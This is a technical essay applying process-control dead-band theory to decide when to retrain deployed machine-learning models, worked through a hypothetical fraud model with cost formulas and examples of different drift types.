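# Dead-band thresholds for retraining and reviewing deployed AI systems: how much drift to tolerate when acting has a fixed cost

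## The decision to act on a drifting model

A dead band is a range of deviation from a target within which an operator does nothing. For example, a central heating boiler with its thermostat set to 20 degrees may stay off until the room cools to 19, because starting it for every tenth of a degree would wear it out. Since the 1960s, process engineers have used the same idea to decide when to readjust a machine that slowly loses accuracy. They set the width of the band by weighing the cost of an adjustment against the cost of running off target until somebody makes it.

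People who run machine-learning models face a similar decision. A model that was accurate at release gets worse as the world becomes less like its training data. Retraining costs money and can go wrong, but leaving the model alone also costs money, usually less visibly. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, describes a fraud model whose error rate climbs five percent in an afternoon. The team can retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence, or wait for next week's scheduled refresh. According to Dasari, most teams use a rule of thumb, such as retraining every night or whenever a dashboard alarm goes off.

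### How a model drifts

A fraud model takes in facts about a payment, such as its amount, merchant and country, and returns a probability that the payment is fraudulent. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sorts drift by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and outcome (here, whether the payment is fraudulent) has changed. In covariate drift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. For example, customers travel more and foreign payments become more common, but each kind of payment is as risky as before. In real concept drift, the relation itself changes. For example, thieves learn to imitate purchases that score as safe, so a payment that would have had a 1% chance of being fraudulent last spring now has a 5% chance. The overall rate of fraud may also change, which statisticians call label shift. Drift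 can arrive abruptly, build up gradually or recur with the seasons. Fraud is a hard case because fraudsters adapt. The team behind Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud-detection product, meets every week to discuss new trends from research into the dark web, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

Other changes start in the system's own data feed or among its users. A redesigned checkout page stops sending one field, a data supplier switches from dollars to cents, or analysts who used to double-check the scores begin to accept them unchecked. Sadeghian and colleagues classify faults in the data feed as data corruption rather than drift, because the recorded inputs change while the relation worth learning does not. Retraining on such data fits the model to the fault, but corruption and real drift can look alike on a chart of error rates.

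### What operators can see, and what acting costs

Operators can watch the error rate, the distribution of the inputs or the distribution of the predictions. Only the error rate bears directly on harm, but measuring it requires labels, the true outcomes, which come late or never. A cardholder may take weeks to dispute a charge, and if the model blocks a payment, nobody may ever find out whether it was legitimate. In other fields each label takes an hour of an expert's time, so a team can label only a small sample.

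*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how much delays in getting labels matter, with mental-health outcomes as the intended use. As the simulated drift grew, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. Another detector used labels and went off when precision had dropped more than 5% from its baseline. Its alerts lagged by several simulation steps when labels were a week late, and it never went off when they were a month late. That failure is partly due to the set-up, because the run had only 20 steps of about 1.7 days each and a month's delay hides 18 of them. A year's delay, which is arguably realistic for mental-health outcomes, would hide a far longer run.

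According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), retraining takes compute and engineering effort and carries operational risk. A team has to gather fresh labelled data, train the new model, compare it with the old one, get any approvals the business requires and release it while engineers watch for problems. Retrained models sometimes do worse than their predecessors, so Sadeghian and colleagues put each one through two stages of canary deployment, a trial on live traffic, before it takes over. All this takes time, and Dasari stresses that the stale model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

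Hardly any of this work depends on how far the old model had drifted. A model half a point off needs the same tests and signatures as one five points off. Engineers would call this a fixed cost, and it is the main reason to think their theory of adjustment might apply.

Practitioners would welcome some theory. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

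### Looking for a cause, or correcting the drift

Industry has two traditions for dealing with a process that drifts. One is statistical process control, which goes back to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, recounts that he sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. The chart shows readings in order of time, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. If the process is stable and its readings follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance. A point outside is therefore a good reason to look for an unusual cause, such as a worn bearing or a bad batch of material, and the remedy depends on what the search finds.

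Engineering process control, also called automatic control, developed in chemical plants and other continuous industries, where raw materials vary and the process is always changing. Engineers there expect drift. They measure the deviation and turn a valve to cancel it, often without knowing its cause.

In *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (1992), Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues compare control charts with automatic control. Control charts suit a process whose successive readings are independent draws from one distribution. Automatic control suits a process that wanders, and it can do harm on a stable one. They also quote an objection to automatic control from the chemical engineer John MacGregor, who wrote in 1988 that one might think of such strategies as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved". They proposed using both methods, with feedback to remove the predictable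 part of the variation and charts on the corrected process to detect anything unexpected.

The division applies fairly well to the fraud model. When an input field goes empty, the team can use a chart to detect the fault, then find and fix its cause. The team can't remove the cause of a slow change in thieves' habits, so it should correct the model instead. Most research on drift detection, though, follows Shewhart's approach. Sadeghian and colleagues observe that researchers judge detectors by their delay and false alarms rather than by whether the response was worth making.

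### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming taught the harm of correcting a stable process with a demonstration he credited to Lloyd Nelson of the Nashua Corporation. Someone repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a mark on a sheet of paper, and each time the marble rolls a little before stopping near the mark. If the funnel stays put, the landing points scatter around the mark with variance s².

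Now the demonstrator tries to help by measuring the error after every drop and shifting the funnel the same distance the other way. If the funnel stands at position f and the random roll on drop n is eₙ, the marble stops at f + eₙ. Shifting the funnel by −(f + eₙ) leaves it at −eₙ, so the next marble stops at eₙ₊₁ − eₙ. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add to 2s². The correction has doubled the variance, because each marble's position now depends on the previous drop's roll as well as its own.

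Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a table of 15 drops from one of Deming's books. The average squared error in that table is 7.6 with the funnel fixed and 20.7 with a correction after each drop. The ratio, 2.7, is above the theoretical 2 because the misses happened to alternate in direction in so short a run. Another of Deming's rules, always placing the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, does worse because the marble wanders off without limit. A team that redefines normal from each new model's first readings is following something close to this rule.

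People who adjust a process can increase its variation by more than the predicted doubling of variance. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018), student volunteers fired a small catapult, first without adjustments and then with instructions to hit 80 inches by adjusting whatever they liked. The distance between the control limits grew from 11.1 inches to 28.1, whereas doubling the variance would have widened it only to about 15.7. This was a classroom exercise with a few dozen launches, but the students, like a machine-learning team, could change several settings at once.

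For a monitored model, much of the scatter is instead measurement noise, the difference between a metric's reading and the true deviation. This noise arises because the labelled sample is small. If a model is exactly on target and the team recalibrates it every week by the full latest reading, the corrections alone give the true deviation, which had been zero, a variance of s².

MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that active control rarely adds variance in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used it with excellent results for decades. The algebra supports this objection when the target moves. Under random-walk drift, the true deviation changes each week by an independent random step with standard deviation σ, the drift volatility, and the steps accumulate. If the team corrects by the full reading every week, the variance of the true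 deviation stays at σ² + s². If it never corrects, the variance after n weeks is nσ² and keeps growing. Correction gives the smaller variance once n exceeds 1 + s²/σ². With noise s of one percentage point and drift volatility σ of half a point, that happens after five weeks.

The funnel experiment's warning applies to stable processes. When a process drifts, the useful question is how often to correct it. The experiment doesn't help answer that because moving the funnel has no cost.

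### The machine tool

In a 1963 paper, the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins assigned a cost to adjusting a process and contrasted a "chemical" process with a "machine tool". In *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, Del Castillo and Göb (2019) call the paper a landmark.

Vander Wiel and colleagues studied an example of the chemical kind, a General Electric polymer plant where operators measured the viscosity of each batch and could change the amount of catalyst in the next one. A moderate change in catalyst cost almost nothing compared with a batch of off-target polymer. When adjustment costs so little, the best policy is to adjust every time, by the amount that brings the expected deviation from target to zero.

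Resetting a machine tool stops production, and the factory pays the same amount for labour, material and lost output whether the correction is large or small. Box and Jenkins assumed such a fixed cost for each adjustment, together with an off-target cost that grows with the square of the deviation, and found that a dead band gives the lowest total cost per unit of time. After each reading, the operator uses a weighted average of past readings to forecast what the next deviation will be if nobody adjusts the tool. The operator leaves the tool alone until the forecast reaches either of two lines at equal distances from the target, then corrects by the whole forecast deviation. The two costs and the drift determine the distance from the target to each line, which is called the trigger level.

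A dead band looks much like a control chart when plotted. Box, Jenkins and MacGregor (1974) noted the resemblance in a parts-manufacturing example in *Some Recent Advances in Forecasting and Control*, but added that the justification was very different. Shewhart's limits mark readings that would be improbable if nothing had changed. A dead band assumes that the process is always changing, and its edges mark the point at which a correction is worth its cost.

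Vander Wiel and colleagues credit George Barnard with a precursor to the idea. In 1959 he suggested treating a control chart mainly as a way to estimate the current mean of a wandering process. They also note that John Bather proved a more general result in the same year as Box and Jenkins. Del Castillo and Göb mention problems of the same form in other fields, including insulin dosing and transfers of cash between branches of a company.

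### A fraud model as the running example

Suppose a hypothetical fraud model scores payments that a first filter has flagged as doubtful. Its average predicted risk should match the observed fraud rate among those payments. If the predictions average 8% and 10% of the payments turn out to be fraudulent, the deviation is two percentage points. The deviation drifts as a random walk with σ = 0.5 points a week. Being off target costs a = $1,000 per squared point per week, so a two-point deviation costs $4,000 a week. Each retraining and release costs C = $40,000, whatever the size of the correction. All these figures are illustrative and rounded to simplify the arithmetic.

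A sensible policy lies somewhere between retraining every week and never retraining. Suppose for now that the team knows the true deviation and that retraining removes it completely and at once. Retraining every week would cost $2.08 million a year and hold the expected off-target cost to $250 a week, or $13,000 a year. Never retraining would cost an expected $344,500 in the first year, about a sixth as much. But uncorrected drift accumulates, and in the fourth year alone never retraining would cost about $2.37 million, more than a year of weekly retraining.

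The example also shows that a detectable deviation may not be worth correcting. With enough labelled payments, a control chart would almost certainly flag a steady deviation of 0.1 points. But that deviation costs $10 a week, so it would take 77 years to cost as much as one retraining.

Much depends on C, the fixed cost of acting. In 2021 Stripe advertised that its infrastructure could retrain its fraud models every day, and a company that can do this may have a low C, as in the chemical process. A team that needs new labels and a committee's approval for each retraining has a high C, like the machinist. In the running example, retraining every week beats retraining every two weeks only if a release costs less than $250.

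The machine-tool rule may not carry over to retraining. Vander Wiel and colleagues state its conditions: an adjustment takes full effect in the next period, the disturbance is a particular kind of accumulating random drift, any adjustment carries a fixed cost, and harm grows with the square of the deviation. The fixed cost is the easiest of these to accept for a deployed model, and the others are doubtful. A machinist chooses how far to move the tool, whereas a team that retrains gets a new model whose error it can only estimate from labels that arrive weeks later. Human review fits the rule even less well, because it costs money as an adjustment does but yields only information, and the machinist's problem includes no such action.

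## How a fixed cost creates a band of inaction

Suppose the machinist's conditions hold for the fraud model. We also assume, as before, that the team always knows the true deviation, d, and that retraining immediately returns it to zero. The team chooses a trigger level Λ and retrains as soon as d reaches Λ or −Λ. A few lines of algebra give the best value of Λ.

### Costs over one cycle

A cycle is the period from one retraining to the next. Each cycle starts with d at zero, and the steps of a random walk are independent, so nothing that happens in one cycle affects the next. The long-run cost per week therefore equals the expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length. This result is the renewal-reward theorem, and Del Castillo and Göb prove that a dead-band policy meets its conditions.

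The average weekly cost is the average cost of a cycle divided by the average length of a cycle. If one cycle lasts 10 weeks and costs $50,000, and another lasts 50 weeks and costs $110,000, together they cost $160,000 over 60 weeks, or about $2,667 a week. Averaging the two weekly rates, $5,000 and $2,200, would give $3,600, which is too high because the $5,000 rate applied for only a sixth of the time.

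The theorem assumes that the process runs indefinitely. Del Castillo and Göb report Crowder's 1992 finding that, when a production run has a known end, the best limits start close to the long-run width and widen as the end approaches. Similarly, a fraud model due for replacement next month is hardly worth retraining, since its successor will remove the deviation anyway.

### The length of a cycle

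Let e be one week's drift. A deviation of d becomes d + e, whose square is d² + 2de + e². Drift is equally likely to go either way, so the middle term averages zero, and e² averages σ². The expected squared deviation therefore rises by σ² every week, whatever the value of d. Over a cycle, it rises by σ² times the expected number of weeks in the cycle.

If the team watches the deviation continuously, every cycle ends exactly at the edge of the dead band, where the squared deviation is Λ². So

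average adjustment interval = Λ²/σ².

When σ is half a point a week, a one-point trigger leads to retraining every 4 weeks on average, and a two-point trigger every 16 weeks. Doubling the band quadruples the average wait because a random walk often reverses direction and cancels some of its earlier movement.

### The average squared deviation

The off-target cost depends on how long the deviation stays at each value between retrainings. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) derives this distribution for a controller that resets a randomly moving signal to zero whenever it hits a limit. The distribution is triangular, highest at zero and falling linearly to zero at each limit.

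To see why, picture thousands of teams with identical models and the same trigger. Models leave the band at its edges and re-enter at zero, which creates a steady flow outwards from the centre. Random drift carries models from more crowded parts of the band to emptier ones, at a rate proportional to the slope of the distribution. The flow is the same at every point between the centre and the edge, so the slope must be constant. The distribution falls to zero at the edge because a model that gets there leaves at once.

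The mean squared deviation under this triangular distribution is Λ²/6, so being off target costs an average of aΛ²/6 a week. The deviation is within half the trigger level three-quarters of the time.

### The fourth-root rule

Adding the cost of retraining, which is C once every Λ²/σ² weeks, gives

cost per week = aΛ²/6 + Cσ²/Λ².

As Λ grows, the off-target term rises and the retraining term falls. Differentiating with respect to Λ² and setting the result to zero gives a/6 = Cσ²/Λ⁴, so the best trigger level is

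Λ = (6Cσ²/a)^(1/4).

At this value the two terms are equal, and they add up to σ√(2aC/3).

The fourth power arises because the average squared deviation and the length of a cycle both grow with Λ². The expected off-target cost of a whole cycle is therefore aΛ⁴/6σ², and the rule sets this equal to C. Retraining whenever the running total of actual harm reaches C would be a mistake, because the deviation may have wandered out to two points and come back to zero by itself. Much of the harm would already have happened, but there would be nothing left to repair.

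The best trigger is proportional to the fourth root of the cost of a release, so a 99% fall in that cost lowers the trigger by only 68%. Economists found the same effect when studying "menu costs", the costs a firm pays to change its prices. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) derives explicit approximate solutions that help explain why inaction matters even when the fixed cost is small. *Real Option AI* (2025), which models decisions about releasing AI systems, also finds that a higher fixed cost widens the band of inaction and makes each intervention larger.

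Faster drift widens the best band, because a repair does not last as long and so is worth less. Doubling the volatility σ widens the band by 41%, but the deviation still reaches the edge sooner, so the average interval between adjustments halves and the total cost doubles.

### What a retraining is worth

So far the algebra has only compared one symmetric band with another. To see why a band makes sense at all, consider how much a team would save by starting from zero instead of from its present deviation. Write V(d) for that saving in expected future costs, and J for the average cost per week under the best policy. Inside the band, V satisfies

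(σ²/2)V″ + ad² = J.

In words, the present off-target cost plus the expected change in V must match the average cost. Solving this with V(0) = 0 and the same value on either side of the target, and putting in the best trigger level, gives

V(d) = C × [2(d/Λ)² − (d/Λ)⁴].

In the running example, this makes a retraining worth about $2,500 at half a point off target, $9,700 at one point and $30,600 at two. Its value reaches the $40,000 cost only at the trigger, so retraining inside the band would cost the team more than it is worth.

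The curve also levels off as it approaches the edge, a condition that *Real Option AI* calls "high contact". A team at the edge is about to pay for retraining anyway, so being slightly closer to the target saves it nothing.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that signals designed for small, cheap updates are a poor guide to when to retrain if each retraining is expensive.

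### The running example solved

For the fraud model, 6Cσ²/a is 6 × 40,000 × 0.25 / 1,000, or 60. The fourth root of 60 is about 2.8, so the team should leave the model alone until its average predicted risk is 2.8 percentage points away from the observed fraud rate, which takes 31 weeks on average. This policy costs $2,580 a week, split equally between retraining and the off-target cost. That is about $134,000 a year, compared with $2.09 million for retraining every week. These figures come from the mathematical model, and no one has measured them on a deployed system.

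The 31 weeks are an average. In the model, half of all cycles end within 24 weeks and one in ten within about eight, while one in fifty lasts more than two years. A team that budgets for a retraining every seven months will therefore often need one earlier or later than planned.

Now suppose better tooling cuts the cost of a release to a sixteenth, $2,500. The best trigger halves, to 1.4 points, and the average interval between retrainings falls to a quarter, about 8 weeks. The total cost also falls to a quarter, $645 a week. Spending on retraining falls to a quarter rather than a sixteenth because the team retrains four times as often.

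A calendar schedule does worse than a trigger in this model. If the team retrains every T weeks regardless of the deviation, the average squared deviation is σ²T/2, whereas a trigger with the same average interval gives σ²T/6. Åström and Bernhardsson found the same threefold difference. A schedule resets models that are still close to target and leaves alone those that drifted quickly. The best calendar schedule retrains every 18 weeks and costs $4,470 a week.

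That is 73% more than the trigger costs, but the comparison assumes that monitoring is free and perfect. *Process Control From An Economic Point of View* (Kramer, 1990) added the cost of monitoring to the costs of adjusting and being off target. In the running example, a team should pay no more than about $1,890 a week for the monitoring that a trigger needs. Having an expert label every case by hand could quickly use up that amount.

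### Checking once a week

Most teams check their metrics at intervals, say every Monday. If the deviation crosses the trigger on a Wednesday, it will often be some way past it by the following Monday. Cycles therefore end outside the band and last longer than the continuous formula predicts.

Del Castillo and Göb give exact formulas for this case. They state them for two metrics, but the same formulas apply to one. Let N be the number of weeks in a cycle and U the deviation at its end, measured in units of σ. With E for an expected value,

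E[N] = E[U²]

and

E[sum of squared deviations at the start of each week] = E[U⁴]/6 − E[N]/2,

where the squared deviations are in units of σ².

The formula for E[N] follows from the earlier argument about squares, and the formula for the expected sum of squares follows from a similar argument about fourth powers. If the deviation is u at the start of a week, the expected value of its fourth power rises by 6u² + 3 during the week. Adding up these increases over a cycle shows that E[U⁴] equals six times the expected sum of squares plus 3E[N], which can be rearranged to give the formula. Box and Jenkins presented both results as approximations, but Del Castillo and Göb point out that they are exact.

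The running example charges for each week according to the deviation at its end, which adds one more week's drift. The off-target cost per week is then

aσ² × (E[U⁴]/(6E[U²]) + ½).

We can check the formula by applying it to weekly retraining. U is then a single normal step, with E[U²] = 1 and E[U⁴] = 3, and the formula gives aσ², or $250 a week, the same figure as before.

To use these formulas for a real band, the team must know how far the deviation has passed the trigger when a cycle ends. Box and Jenkins approximated this by assuming that, before the next step, the deviation was equally likely to be anywhere in the band. The assumption is poor for wide bands, and Del Castillo and Göb had to correct their two-metric version with simulations.

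A random walk with normal steps overshoots a distant boundary by an average of 0.583 times the standard deviation of one step. Herman Chernoff found this constant in 1965 while designing statistical tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and he corrected for the overshoot by lowering the boundary by that average. Financial engineers found the same constant in the 1990s while pricing options whose underlying asset is checked only at set times. Dieker and Lagos (2017), in *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times*, showed how the two results are connected.

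For the fraud model, the overshoot is 0.583 × 0.5, or 0.29 points, so a team that checks weekly should use a trigger of about 2.5 points instead of 2.8. Minimizing the cost from the exact formulas, with the distribution of the overshoot included, gives the same trigger. The average interval remains 31 weeks. The cost is about $2,750 a week, $170 above the figure for continuous checking, mostly because each week's cost in the example is based on the deviation at the end of the week, when it has had the longest time to grow.

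Leaving out the correction makes little difference here. If the team checks weekly against 2.8 points, its average interval stretches to 38 weeks and its costs rise by 2%. The correction matters more when checks are rare or the band is narrow. The overshoot grows with the square root of the time between checks, so it is 0.11 points with daily checks and 0.58 with a check every four weeks. With the $2,500 release and weekly checks, leaving out the correction adds about 6% to the cost.

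### How wrong the costs can be

Few teams could say whether a retraining costs them $40,000 or $80,000, because a delayed project or the risk of a bad release is harder to value than engineers' time. Fortunately, the rule doesn't need a precise estimate of the cost.

Suppose the team uses a trigger k times the best one. In the continuous model, the off-target cost is then k² times its best value and the retraining cost 1/k² times its best value. Since the two were equal, the total is multiplied by

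(k² + 1/k²)/2.

Rounding the trigger from 2.8 points to 3 raises the total cost by about 1%, but setting it twice as high as it should be more than doubles the total. An error in C causes a much smaller error in the trigger, because the trigger depends on the fourth root of C. If the team believes a retraining costs $80,000 when it really costs $40,000, it sets the trigger at 3.3 points, 19% too high, and pays about 6% more than it needs to. If it believes the cost is $20,000, it sets the trigger too low and also pays about 6% more.

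A tenfold error is more serious. If the team estimates the cost at $400,000, it waits for a deviation of almost 5 points, which takes 98 weeks on average. If it estimates $4,000, it retrains every 10 weeks. Either way, it pays 74% more than it needs to, an extra $99,000 or so a year.

Errors in a, the harm per squared point, have the same effect as errors in C, because only the ratio of C to a enters the rule. If the team doubles both by mistake, the trigger doesn't change, but if it doubles C and halves a, the ratio is wrong by a factor of four and the policy costs 25% more than it should. Drift volatility, σ, needs more care than either a or C. The trigger depends on the square root of σ, so misjudging σ by a factor of two is enough to add 25%. The team can estimate σ from its own records, whereas a and C are partly matters of judgement.

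Del Castillo and Göb computed costs for two metrics and similarly found that the cost was "fairly flat" around its minimum. They concluded that small departures from the best trigger did not matter in practice.

### Choosing from a table

When C is hard to state, Del Castillo and Göb recommend listing the average adjustment interval and the mean squared deviation for each trigger, and letting the user pick an acceptable pair. Box and Luceño had already stressed this approach for a single metric in 1997. For the fraud model, the continuous formulas give the following choices. The typical deviation is the square root of the mean squared deviation, and the last column gives the fixed intervention cost for which each trigger would be best.

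| Trigger level (points) | Average adjustment interval (weeks) | Typical deviation (points) | Implied cost of one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | $670 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 0.6 | $3,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.8 | $10,700 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 1.0 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 36 | 1.2 | $54,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.6 | $171,000 |

A manager who can't put a price on retraining may still know that the team can retrain about twice a year and that a typical error of one point is tolerable. That manager would choose a trigger of 2.5 points, which in the running example costs 2% more than the best trigger.

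The table still needs an estimate of σ, since the intervals depend on it. The manager also still puts a value on retraining, because picking a row implies a ratio of C to a. The last column shows the retraining cost each row implies. If a risk committee insists on a typical deviation of 0.4 points, it is acting as though a retraining cost $670. A team that knows the true figure is nearer $40,000 can then ask whether the committee thinks an error does far more harm than $1,000 per squared point per week, or hadn't considered the cost of retraining every month.

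## How drift, harm and imperfect repair change the threshold

The 2.8-point trigger depends on three assumptions: drift follows a random walk, harm grows with the square of the drift, and repair is perfect and immediate. Some departures from these assumptions change the trigger far more than others.

### Steady decay

Some models get worse in one direction, as a cutting tool wears. If the deviation grows by δ points every week, it is δt after t weeks, and the off-target cost of a cycle of T weeks adds up to aδ²T³/3. The cost per week is

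aδ²T²/3 + C/T,

which is lowest when

T = (3C/(2aδ²))^(1/3).

Suppose the fraud model decays by exactly 0.1 points a week. The best interval is then 18 weeks, and the deviation at each retraining is 1.8 points. A team using a 1.8-point trigger would retrain on the same days as a team using an 18-week schedule. Monitoring would be useful only for learning δ and noticing if it changed.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes something close to this case, a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Without retraining, its ROC-AUC fell steadily from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers retrained the classifier every quarter, its performance jumped back up each time. *Temporal Generalization* (2025)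 likewise plots a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month.

The rate of decay depends on the model as well as on the world. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many kinds of model on portraits, product reviews and research abstracts from one period, then tested them on later periods. The models that were most accurate on data from their own period tended to decay fastest, because they relied on details that soon changed. Models built on frozen pretrained encoders were less accurate at first but decayed more gradually. By the formula, halving δ lengthens the best interval by 59% and cuts the total cost by 37%, so a team with expensive releases might reasonably choose the model that is less accurate at first.

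A machinist who expects steady wear can set the tool slightly off target in the direction opposite to the wear, so that the error reaches zero halfway through the cycle. *Optimal control of a production process subject to random deterioration* (1990) treats the starting level and the readjustment level as a joint decision. If the fraud model could start 1.4 points on the other side of the target, the best interval would rise to 29 weeks and the weekly cost would fall from $3,300 to $2,080. A team can offset drift in average predicted risk this way by adding a margin to every prediction, but it can't offset staleness itself because the model can't be trained on fraud that hasn't happened yet.

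Real drift is often part steady and part random. Over T weeks the steady part moves the deviation by δT, and the random part typically moves it by σ√T. With δ at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, the two are equal at 25 weeks, and before then the random part is typically larger. The best symmetric trigger is 2.7 points, and the best calendar schedule still costs 66% more. The team could lower the cost further with unequal triggers, tolerating a larger deviation on the side where steady drift moves the model back toward its target. *Dead band adjustment charts with asymmetric off-target costs, deterministic process drift* (Luceno, 2003) lists steady drift as one of three situations that call for unequal limits.

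### Sudden shifts

A model's deviation can jump within days when hospitals change their diagnostic codes or a pandemic arrives. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) used records containing both events to build a model of suicide risk. A jump like this calls for a different calculation because the deviation then stays at its new level.

Suppose a shift moves the deviation from zero to h points, and the new conditions will last n weeks before another shift makes the model obsolete anyway. Retraining at once saves ah²n, so it pays if h is greater than

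√(C/(an)).

The fraud team should correct any shift larger than 0.9 points if conditions last a year, but only shifts of at least two points if they last ten weeks.

The 2.8-point band would do badly here because it would leave a two-point shift uncorrected for the whole year. That would cost $208,000, as much as five retrainings.

Control charts are more useful for this kind of drift because the difficulty is noticing a rare event. *Integration of sequential process adjustment and process monitoring* recommends combining a chart with a series of adjustments when shocks are infrequent, and finds that a series works better than a single adjustment for almost every kind of shift. But it measures success by the average squared deviation, which leaves out the cost of each adjustment. Few teams would want to make a series of adjustments at $40,000 each.

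The team also has to guess how long the new conditions will last. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) study a provider with a limited average training budget. They prove that spending heavily right after each change and then stopping is the best plan only if the expected remaining life of the new conditions shrinks as they age. For some fraud schemes, it probably grows. Most disappear within days, but one that has lasted two months may well last another six. Waiting to see whether a scheme survives before retraining could then be sensible, although the proof concerns a provider who pays for training time rather than a fixed sum per release.

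Another reason to wait is that a team has hardly any data from the new conditions on the first day. In *When to Retrain after Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) note that retraining too early fits the model to passing noise, while retraining too late keeps the outdated model in service. They compared retraining on 128, 512 and 2,048 new readings. With a small neural network, 512 gave the best results on a simulated chemical plant and the worst on motion-capture data. Their test predicts each new reading from similar earlier ones, and signals that there is enough data once giving extra weight to the closest matches no longer makes the predictions worse. In most comparisons, it came close to or beat the best fixed size, without requiring a team to know that size beforehand.

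A rough calculation shows how long the wait might be. Let each week's labels measure the new fraud rate with a standard error of s points. After w weeks of collecting labels, the retrained model starts with a squared error of about s²/w. Waiting costs ah² a week, and the remaining error costs as²/w a week for the n weeks that the new model serves. The sum is lowest when

w = s√n/h.

If s is one point and the model will be in service for another year, the team should collect labels for 3.6 weeks after a two-point shift and for half as long after a four-point shift. The harm per squared point doesn't affect these times, because it scales the harm from waiting and the harm from a poor repair equally. Both times are minimums, since they cover only the average prediction and a full model has much more to learn.

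### Drift that comes back

A seasonal deviation will correct itself if the team does nothing. If the fraud model's deviation swung between three points above target and three below over 52 weeks, with no other drift, never retraining would cost $4,500 a week on average. With the 2.8-point trigger, the team would retrain just before the peak, when the deviation was about to reverse. Within four months the new model would be 2.8 points off in the other direction, and the team would have to retrain again. It would retrain four times a year, at a total cost of about $5,150 a week, more than if it never retrained.

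The obvious remedy is to keep what the model learned last time. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) assigns a separate forecaster to each pattern in a time series, so that it can be reused when the pattern returns. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a store is worth having. It uses a model that predicts from a set of recent labelled examples and adapts when the examples change, without retraining. In the first five batches after an old pattern returned, a window of the latest examples gave accuracies between 0.17 and 0.51. Stored examples of the right pattern gave at least 0.99, but emptying the window when a change was detected and starting again with new examples, which needs no store, gave 0.81 to 0.88.

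The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the advantage of recall is essentially the area between the stored examples' accuracy and the learning curve. Recall therefore helped little with patterns that took 50 examples to relearn, but a lot with those that took more than 1,000. The stored segments also have to line up with the true changes. When the researchers cut them 200 examples out of line, a gain of 3.1 percentage points over learning afresh became a loss of 3.7.

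For the fraud team, bringing back last December's model might avoid the cost of new labels, though it would still need testing. A team could also add the season as a model input, but the benefit may be limited. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines decision models that can pass items to human reviewers, on streams with a known cycle. Where the cycle degraded the model, seasonal terms helped it keep to its promised performance but sent more items to reviewers. Resetting the decision threshold from each window of data worked better. However, resetting a threshold takes little work, and the comparison might come out differently if every reset carried the cost of a release.

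### The shape of harm

Squared harm is a natural choice when a prediction feeds a decision with a cut-off. Suppose the company blocks every payment whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. A small error in the predictions reverses only the decisions close to the cut-off, where blocking and allowing are almost equally good. Doubling the deviation doubles both the number of reversed decisions and the average harm from each, so the total harm quadruples.

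In other uses the harm is proportional to the deviation. A bank might hold a reserve in proportion to predicted fraud and pay a constant price for each dollar too many or too few. If the harm is a times the size of the deviation, the triangular distribution gives an average off-target cost of aΛ/3 a week. Adding Cσ²/Λ² for retraining and minimizing the sum gives

Λ = (6Cσ²/a)^(1/3),

where a is now in dollars per point per week. With a at $1,000, the fraud team should wait for a deviation of 3.9 points, which takes 61 weeks on average. The trigger is wider than before because harm beyond one point now grows more slowly. Using 2.8 points by mistake would cost 13% more than necessary. The cube root also makes the trigger more sensitive to costs. If a release becomes 16 times cheaper, the trigger shrinks by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.

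Harm may also depend on the direction of the error. Underestimating the risk of fraud lets thieves through, while overestimating it annoys customers, and there is no reason for the two to be equally harmful. Sadeghian and colleagues mention fraud as a case where false alarms and misses should be weighted differently. Their software allows this, but their experiments weight both equally.

Suppose predictions that are too low cost $1,000 per squared point per week, as before, and predictions that are too high cost $250. Applying the fourth-root rule to each side separately would give triggers of 2.8 points for low predictions and 3.9 for high ones, but the best pair is 2.6 and 4.3. A model that predicts too high has a long way to drift before it does expensive harm, so the team gains less by moving it back to zero. The same reasoning favours acting sooner when predictions are too low. The best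 symmetric band, 3.1 points either way, costs 13% more than the best pair. If the team can choose where the new model starts, it should have the model predict slightly too much fraud, because errors in that direction cost less.

### Displacement or loss

Many dashboards show a model's loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The excess loss is the amount by which the current loss exceeds that of the best model of the same kind for today's data. If θ stands for the model's parameters and θ* for their best present values, then for small displacements

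excess loss ≈ ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. There is no first-order term because the loss is flat at its minimum. Xiong and colleagues use a second-order approximation of this kind to compute, in one step, a model that should hold up under a range of plausible future drifts.

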